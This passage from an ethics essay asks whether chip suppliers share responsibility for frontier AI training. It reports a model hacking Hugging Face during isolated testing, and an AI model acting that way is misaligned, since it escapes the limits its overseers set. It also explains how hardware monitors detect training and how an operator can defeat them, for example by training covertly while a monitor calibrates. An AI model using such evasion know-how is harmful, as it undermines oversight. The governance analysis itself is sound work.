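Nvidia had singled out one lawful use of a general-purpose product and restricted it on most of the gaming cards it shipped. Smith had not seen the limit interfere with anything else. The limit didn't ruin the business either, since gaming revenue that summer was 85% higher than a year earlier, though almost any card would have sold during the shortage. A chipmaker that has done this can't credibly claim that how people use its products is none of its concern, or that no product can be designed to restrict one use and allow others.

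The case doesn't prove that such a limit will hold against determined buyers. On the day of the announcement, Smith and Cutress warned that breaking one driver would let miners remove the limit from every RTX 3060. The limit probably didn't help gamers much. The RTX 3060 sold out on its first day, while the limit was still intact, and TechPowerUp attributes the end of the shortage to falling cryptocurrency prices and Ethereum's switch.

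Still, the limit had some value while it lasted. For about a year after May 2021, someone who wanted only to mine Ethereum could not get full speed from a limited RTX 3080. Miners buy cards to make money, so a card that earned less was worth less to them. A frontier laboratory might react differently. If Nvidia halved the training speed of its chips, a laboratory with enough money could buy twice as many, which would benefit Nvidia.

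### Why training is harder to single out

Ethereum mining was easy to recognize because it consisted almost entirely of fetching scattered pieces of data from memory, which few other programs do. Miners could do little to disguise it because each had to perform the same calculation exactly, or the network would reject the result.

Training is much less distinctive. Like inference, it consists mostly of multiplying tables of numbers, an operation that some scientific programs also use. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes modern GPUs as optimized for this operation in both deep learning and scientific computing. A laboratory can also rewrite its training program at any time, because nobody else has to accept the result.

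Researchers have nevertheless become quite good at recognizing training from outside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electric current that GPUs drew while running 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. From five seconds of measurements, they could distinguish training from inference and from other computing with 97% accuracy. The step in which the chip adjusts the model's parameters seems particularly easy to recognize. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a monitor that learns what permitted work looks like and flags anything else. It caught nearly all the training he tried to hide, but it can fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while the monitor is learning.

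Blocking training automatically is much harder than recognizing it. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 20,000 accelerators with one monitor each would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. An inspector could compare readings from many chips before acting, but a hospital could not tolerate a chip that slowed down at every alarm.

These methods also identify training in general, and most people who train models don't work at frontier laboratories. A limit that stopped all training would have stopped AlphaFold and GraphCast. It would also fail to stop the parts of frontier research that consist of inference, such as most of the computing in reinforcement learning.

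Frontier training runs stand out mainly by their size, since they link many thousands of chips. A finished model with ten trillion parameters, the size Nvidia uses in an example for its Vera Rubin machines, would fit in the memory of 18 Rubin GPUs at four bits per parameter. Serving many users at once takes more memory, but a rack of 72 GPUs would have more than enough. A limit on the number of linked chips would therefore affect frontier training far more than inference.

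Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a proposal of this kind, which grew out of a US request for comments on export rules. Each chip could exchange data quickly with an approved group of others, but at less than 1 gigabyte a second with any chip outside it. A Rubin GPU exchanges data with the rest of its rack thousands of times as fast.

Such a limit has two problems. First, some benign users, such as the Japanese robotics project with its 27,500 Rubin GPUs, also need large clusters. Ansari finds no published analysis of what link speed would prevent frontier training while allowing ordinary supercomputing. Second, engineers are learning to train models over slow connections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites research at Google DeepMind that cut the communication needed about a hundredfold, and recommends using such limits only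 alongside others that track total computing. According to Ansari, startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. That is a thousandth the size of the model in Nvidia's example, so the limit might still work today, but the gap will probably narrow.

### Licenses and slower chips

A chipmaker can also restrict the use of its products by contract. In early January 2018, Nvidia added a clause to the license for its GeForce drivers that forbade using them in data centers. Without the drivers, a gaming card loses much of its value. Nvidia told The Register that it had never designed these cards to run day and night in crowded racks (*Nvidia*, 2018). Critics suspected that it was protecting its more expensive products, since a top gaming card cost $699 and a data-center card more than $9,000. One technician at a medical research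 facility called the change "frankly disgusting," because many researchers got by with the cheaper cards. Nvidia replied that it did not intend to stop smaller-scale research.

The clause is still in Nvidia's license, along with an exception for blockchain processing. So the license allows people to fill a data center with gaming cards and mine cryptocurrency on them, a use Nvidia tried to discourage three years later.

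A license can distinguish between uses that no circuit could tell apart, such as a university's research and a company's product. A chip company could also use a contract to allow a laboratory to run inference on its chips but not training runs above a certain size. But a contract only restrains people who care about the consequences of breaking it. Nvidia said it would approach violators case by case and try to meet their needs, which is unlikely to deter them. A laboratory that depends on its supplier for repairs and next year's chips has more to lose than an anonymous cryptocurrency miner, while a smuggler has less to lose than either.

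Nvidia has also made weaker versions of its data-center chips to comply with export rules. After the United States restricted exports to China in October 2022, the company offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 that exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. It later offered the H800, a similar version of the H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which rivaled leading American models, so the slower links did not greatly hinder a capable team. In 2023 the government changed its test for restricted chips to count arithmetic speed, and Nvidia designed the H20. It had roughly a seventh of the H100's speed at low-precision arithmetic but slightly faster memory, which made it much better suited to running models than to training them.

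The H20 is the closest thing yet to a chip that favors one use of AI over another. Its slowness is also harder to undo than a driver setting, because software can't add circuits to a chip. But buyers can still train a model on it by using more chips for longer. The export rules were also never meant to separate harmful uses from benign ones, and they slowed down Chinese hospitals as well as Chinese laboratories.

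### Limits built into the chip

Current proposals go further than any of these products. Many involve a digital license that the chip itself reads. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes three parts of such a scheme:

- A license, which a regulator or manufacturer signs electronically so that the chip can detect forgeries.
- A meter, which counts something such as clock cycles or data sent between chips.
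- A throttle, which slows the chip down or stops it when no valid license is present.

In one version that Ansari describes, a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed when its license expires. Intel has already sold processors with a comparable system, in which customers pay to switch on extra features. A hospital might receive a permanent license for a small cluster, while a laboratory would have to apply for enough computing to train its next model. Whoever issues the license would decide how much computing each customer gets, so the chip would not need to recognize training.

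*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argues that manufacturers could add a basic version to some existing chips within a year through a firmware update. Stronger versions need new hardware. Ansari reports an estimate that the hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use, or five and a half to eight years in total. Of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's survey, the ones that would constrain a determined government are the least developed.

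Manufacturers know best what is feasible, but they also have an interest in the answer. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to verify that advanced chips have not been diverted. The bill concerns a chip's location rather than its use. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account. It offers data centers optional software that can report where their chips are, as Tom's Hardware describes in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

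### Security, ownership and trust

In August 2025, Nvidia set out its objections to built-in controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argues that any remote off-switch would greatly help hackers, and points out that Nvidia's GPUs are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a backdoor for the US government, which promoted it in 1993. Researchers soon found serious flaws in the design.

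The danger varies with the kind of limit. A hacker who takes over a system that can disable chips remotely might shut down hospitals. A fixed cap on links between chips gives the hacker nothing to take over, and a CT scanner would never reach it. The hash-rate limiter did not let Nvidia switch off cards either. Licensing schemes are in between, since they need secret keys that thieves could steal, and a hospital might lose the use of its chips if a renewal went wrong.

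Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Most owners would object to that, but they might object less to the speed limiters that European law requires on heavy trucks, because nobody operates those remotely and every buyer knows about them. Nvidia followed this model when it announced its Lite Hash Rate cards, labeling the boxes and leaving cards already sold unrestricted. A firmware update that restricted chips customers had already bought would be harder to defend.

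Foreign buyers have another reason for distrust. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking functions in the H20 shortly before the company published its objections, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. A country that runs its hospitals and banks on American chips will not want Washington to be able to disable them in a trade dispute. Some proposals would require several governments to agree first, but Ansari says nobody has worked out the details. This objection is weaker for an American laboratory, which is already subject to American law, though it could still worry that the government would use the licenses to favor its competitors.

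### How good must a limit be?

If the critics are right about frontier training, a chipmaker can't reasonably be blamed for leaving out a device that no one has built yet, but letting it wait for a perfect one would be too lenient. The Chip Security Act, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law. A moral duty could hardly stop at that date, since a company that learns of a better technique a year later has a reason to adopt it.

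Ansari thinks the limit should be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, as in nuclear inspections. The operator may be able to defeat it, but would leave traces that an inspector would find. This standard suits large laboratories. NiceHash could advertise its bypass because its customers had little to fear, while a company with known premises and thousands of employees would have trouble keeping a bypass secret. The company would also have to defeat the limit on thousands of chips at once. Miners needed only a single leaked driver, but the 2024 firmware proposal notes that some attacks need expensive equipment and might not work reliably on that scale.

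The break-even test for imperfect controls implies that a limit can be worth using even if it stops only a modest share of the risky use, provided that it places very little burden on benign users. Nvidia seems to have reasoned this way about cryptocurrency mining. It kept extending its mining limiter, even though it knew miners had already got around it once, because making the cards somewhat less attractive to them was better than nothing. Having done that to keep cards in stock for gamers, Nvidia could not consistently refuse a safe limit on frontier training that placed little burden on other users merely because some customers would get around it, although it could still refuse a limit that exposed hospitals to hackers.

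A limit must meet a much higher standard if the seller wants to use it as an excuse. It would have to be good enough that the seller could reasonably expect it to prevent the training. If supplying a laboratory is wrong, adding a restriction that the seller expects the laboratory's engineers to remove within a month doesn't make the sale right.

A supplier that knows its customer is a frontier laboratory can refuse the order or attach conditions to it. Both are surer than a limit built into the chips, so omitting the limit would be a minor fault compared with the sale itself. Built-in limits are more useful when chips pass to a new user after customer checks are over. When SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, any promise its owner had made to Nvidia about training would not automatically have bound Anthropic, but a hardware limit would have remained in place.

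## What if frontier AI training is itself mostly beneficial?

Making chips that cannot train frontier models would prevent whatever good those models do, along with the harm. The people who run the AI laboratories expect the good to be enormous. If they are right, suppliers concede too much when they point to gamers and hospitals to defend their sales, because they let critics count frontier training as the harmful use. A supplier could reply that frontier training is mostly beneficial too.

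### Three levels of use

When the risky use of a dual-use good itself has both good and bad results, we can call the case nested dual use. With AI chips there are three levels, each inside the one before:

1. The chip. People use it to play games, read hospital scans, run finished models or train frontier models.
2. The training run. A laboratory uses thousands of chips to produce a single model, whose useful and dangerous abilities come from the same set of parameters.
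3. The finished model. People may use it to check code, look for new drugs or plan a cyberattack. It may also do things that no user asked for.

A chip company can separate good uses of its chips from bad ones by choosing its customers, since it can supply a hospital and turn away an AI laboratory. A laboratory can do something similar with a finished model by blocking dangerous requests and closing the accounts of people who make them. But nobody can divide a training run this way. The training that enables a model to help design a vaccine may also enable it to help someone make a virus more dangerous, so a supplier can't provide computing for the vaccine alone.

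Laboratories can still influence the kind of model they get, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the chance of disaster is not fixed but depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. But the laboratory makes these choices, and the supplier contributes to whatever model results.

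Nested dual use also changes which benefits a supplier may count. A hospital's scans canceled out of the expected-value comparison because they would happen whether or not the supplier sold chips to the laboratory. The benefits of a new model count in favor of the sale, because they are lost if the laboratory can't train it.

### Harm with and without a wrongdoer

Critics fear both that people will misuse a finished model and that the model will cause harm through its own unintended behavior. Misuse resembles ordinary dual use. If a criminal uses Claude to plan a cyberattack, Anthropic is much like a shopkeeper whose customer misuses a knife, and the company that rented Anthropic its chips is like the shopkeeper's supplier. Anthropic and the criminal have both made choices since that company supplied the chips.

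An AI model can act in unintended ways before any later user does something wrong with it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, while OpenAI was testing it in an isolated environment, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026). Anthropic and Meta later acknowledged that their systems had also carried out hacks.

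The difference matters to suppliers because when a model causes harm by itself, they have no user to blame, and only the laboratory's decisions stand between the chip sale and the harm. A billion harmless users would be good evidence that people rarely misuse a model, but little evidence of what the model might do in a test before its release.

Hähnel distinguishes between first-order and higher-order dual-use risks. A risk is first-order if someone can use the good directly for a bad purpose, such as making dangerous microbes with gene-editing tools. A risk is higher-order if the good causes harm indirectly, through the knowledge or further technologies it helps people produce. For example, someone might use a language model to learn how to build a bomb or to program a more specialized AI system for a malicious purpose.

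Using a GPU to guess passwords poses a first-order risk, which a seller can assess if the buyer honestly says what they plan to do. Using one to train a model poses a higher-order risk. Even if a laboratory honestly says it plans to train a model, the seller will still not know what the model will be able to do. Hähnel thinks it is impossible or nearly impossible to measure how likely higher-order harms are.

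Hähnel also uses "higher-order" for unintended harms caused by the technology itself, so the label covers both of the critics' fears. His example from biology is British researchers who tried to create chickens resistant to bird flu and, in his account, ended up with a virus that could replicate in human lung cells. He quotes Selgelid's observation that making especially dangerous pathogens may create serious risks even if nobody misuses them. Hähnel also imagines a future AI system whose "unintentional" behavior causes harm, and worries that nobody would clearly be responsible for it.

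That worry seems exaggerated in the case of frontier training. Perhaps nobody intended what OpenAI's model did, but OpenAI decided to train it and to test it under particular conditions. If those conditions were careless, OpenAI was responsible. A supplier could share that responsibility only if it had reason to know about the carelessness.

### The benefits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He has personal reasons to hope so. His father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

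Amodei's medical hopes are a forecast, but people already benefit a good deal from frontier models. OpenAI's products have around one billion users, by Epoch AI's count, and Anthropic's customers pay it billions of dollars a quarter, presumably because they find Claude useful. Amodei adds that frontier models are likely to be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

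Suppliers can't credit all of AI's achievements to frontier training. AlphaFold and GraphCast are specialized models for proteins and weather, and a supplier could support more work of that kind while refusing a frontier laboratory. The argument for frontier models is that one general system can help with many problems, including some that no specialized model addresses. Amodei writes that AI is now surpassing human abilities in "domain after domain."

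Only the benefits a new model adds beyond those of existing models should count in favor of training it. If every laboratory stopped training tomorrow, OpenAI's billion users would still have the models they use now.

### What insiders say about the danger

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of pre-training research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human goals and values. He agreed with Coxon that developers sincerely believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance of that happening within the next decade at more than 10% (VandeHei and Allen 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). He thinks Anthropic is trying its best, but said it has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and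 is not clearly on track to develop such a plan.

Hubinger considers the danger from current models low, and worries about later systems that could improve themselves. His estimate therefore covers a decade of AI development, not one training run. If 40 frontier runs over the decade carried equal and independent risks, a total risk of 10% would mean about 0.26% per run. That is more than twice the one-in-a-thousand chance in the invented example of chip sales. But the danger is unlikely to be spread evenly. On Hubinger's view, most of it would come from later runs, and an early run might be dangerous mainly because it helps a laboratory reach them.

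There are reasons to be wary of a personal estimate like this. Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favor them. Hubinger still works for Anthropic, so this criticism could apply to him too. It is harder to suspect Coxon of this motive, because he had just quit his job there. In its August safety report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from AI doing autonomous research as low, though it was less confident than before. Huang's estimate is zero, but it covers only the period up to 2030.

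A supplier doesn't have to accept Hubinger's figure, but it has reason to ask questions when a customer's own head of alignment science has published it.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei argues for building more slowly, but not stopping. In his November essay, he proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and measures to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next.

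Anthropic has adopted a weaker version on its own. It will wait 14 days, as an experiment, and it delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and protect the model's parameters from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

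He thinks a complete halt would be infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits. He also believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei's essays don't settle whether frontier training is wrong, since people could agree with most of what he says about the benefits and risks and still disagree on that question. What a supplier may ethically do depends on the answer.

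### If training is permissible on balance

If the benefits of frontier training justify its risks, a supplier has no wrong to be complicit in. This would be a much better defense than the general-purpose one, because it doesn't depend on how the other chips are used. Even a company that sold all its chips to frontier laboratories could use it.

Even if training is permissible in general, some runs may not be. Driving does more good than harm, but lending a car to someone who is drunk is still wrong. If Amodei is right that the danger depends on how developers build AI, a supplier can infer little about one laboratory that skips its safety tests from a favorable judgment of the whole industry.

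Whether frontier training is beneficial also depends on the alternative. It may be much better than never building more capable models and still be worse than building them a little later with more care. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI will eventually prevent 20 million deaths a year, and that a six-week delay in training postpones this benefit by six weeks. About 2.3 million more people would die because of the delay. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.03 percentage points. On Huang's view that there is no danger, the delay would be a terrible waste. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% would accept the delay even if it removed only about 1/350 of that risk.

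The death of Amodei's father is a reminder that delay harms people too. But a supplier who relies on the benefits of AI has to show that they justify this particular training run now, and a list of diseases that AI might cure is not enough to show that.

### If nobody agreed to the risk

Some critics would reject the whole calculation because a laboratory that risks everyone's life has not asked for their consent. Similarly, a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who has refused, even if the operation would probably help. In November, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety drew attention to the risks the company was taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that the statement has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates.

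If it is wrong to impose such a risk without consent, the benefits don't excuse the laboratory, and a supplier that knowingly provides the computing power shares in the wrong. Its share may be smaller than the laboratory's, since it is a material cooperator and doesn't control the training.

Requiring consent would forbid far too much. Airlines don't ask permission from everyone who lives under a flight path, and no government could build a power station if each neighbor had a veto. People with incurable diseases haven't agreed to wait for a cure either. A critic can answer that withholding a possible cure is different from endangering someone, and that sick people have no right to have others risk their neighbors' lives for them. This is a good answer about the sick, but a consent requirement would still forbid airlines from flying over people who haven't agreed to it.

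A weaker principle seems more defensible. People may impose small risks on others as part of a fair system that benefits nearly everyone, as Hansson's rule allows, but very large risks need approval from some public authority. Hardly anyone would think one company's board should decide whether to take a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody. An elected government could approve a training run on behalf of its own citizens, much as it licenses a nuclear power station. It could not so easily approve one on behalf of people in other countries, who would face the same risk.

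Under this weaker principle, a supplier would share in a wrong if it knowingly equipped a laboratory whose project posed a very large risk that no public authority had approved. Because the size of the risk still matters, the principle doesn't apply to a sale for a training run that adds almost no danger.

Laboratories often reply that if they stopped, someone less careful would go ahead. Coxon says this fear keeps Anthropic racing. The excuse is weaker when a supplier makes it, because a supplier may equip several of the competitors. SpaceX trains its own models and rents computing power to both Anthropic and Google. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. A company in that position can't treat the race as outside its influence, although any one of its customers could switch to Google's or Amazon's chips.

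### If training is permissible only with safeguards

A middle position is that frontier training is permissible if the laboratory takes adequate precautions and wrong otherwise. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, the bioethicist Williams-Jones takes a similar view of dual-use research. He asks who can notice a risk and what they can do about it, and argues that greater risks justify stronger oversight. He thinks institutions that take too little precaution become complicit in avoidable harm, while too much precaution makes researchers afraid to do useful work.

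A large supplier is well placed to demand precautions from a laboratory, because the laboratory can't train a model without computing power. The supplier may therefore have a duty of conditional supply, which means selling or renting chips only to laboratories that agree to take precautions. One reason to think so is Uniacke's claim that supplying the means of a harm strengthens one's duty to prevent it. The supplier could borrow terms from Amodei's proposed law, such as requiring the laboratory to admit outside evaluators, publish a risk assessment before a large run and wait a set time before using a new model to build its successor.

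SpaceX's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic is a partial precedent. Musk reserved the right to reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, though Fortune (2026) notes that this right did not appear in the formal press release. It is a badly designed safeguard in any case, because it takes effect only after the harm, and if the harm is extinction, nobody will be left to take back the chips. A useful condition has to concern what the laboratory does before any harm occurs.

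SpaceX can get out of the lease, since either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (凤凰网, 2026). But a laboratory could do a lot of training in 90 days, and a supplier can use such a clause for reasons unrelated to safety. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that SpaceX could cancel the lease when computing power was scarce and sign a new one at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the arrangement works both ways, since SpaceX will earn less if computing becomes cheap.

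A supplier would also have to be willing to lose the money. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing capacity, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports from the company's filings. Conditions that didn't put the whole contract at risk would be easier to enforce. For example, a supplier could deliver chips in stages and hold back the next 50,000 until the evaluators had reported on the last model. The laboratory's existing customers could keep using its finished models in the meantime.

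If one supplier sets conditions, a laboratory may simply buy from another, and a careful laboratory that accepts them is at a disadvantage if its rivals buy chips without them. A law would solve both problems by binding everyone. Until there is one, a supplier can start with conditions that its customer already accepts in principle. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, so it would lose little by promising its suppliers that it will continue, and the promise would make it harder to stop if competition became fiercer.

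Complying with even a good law might not fulfill the supplier's duty. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes with approval Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not by itself protect AI companies from liability if they fail to take reasonable care. It would be hard to justify holding AI companies to that standard while excusing their suppliers because nobody had required them to ask for more.

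The most serious objection is that the available safeguards may not be good enough. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that careful work can make the risks very small without arguing for it, and calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate." Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to allow time for an agreement.

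If Lifland is right, a contract that requires evaluators and a 14-day wait makes a dangerous project slightly less dangerous. That may be worth having if the laboratory would otherwise get the same chips without conditions, but it doesn't make the sale permissible. Selling with conditions makes sense if the supplier believes that the laboratory can meet them and that the training will then be acceptably safe. A supplier who shares Lifland's view of the safeguards should turn down the order.
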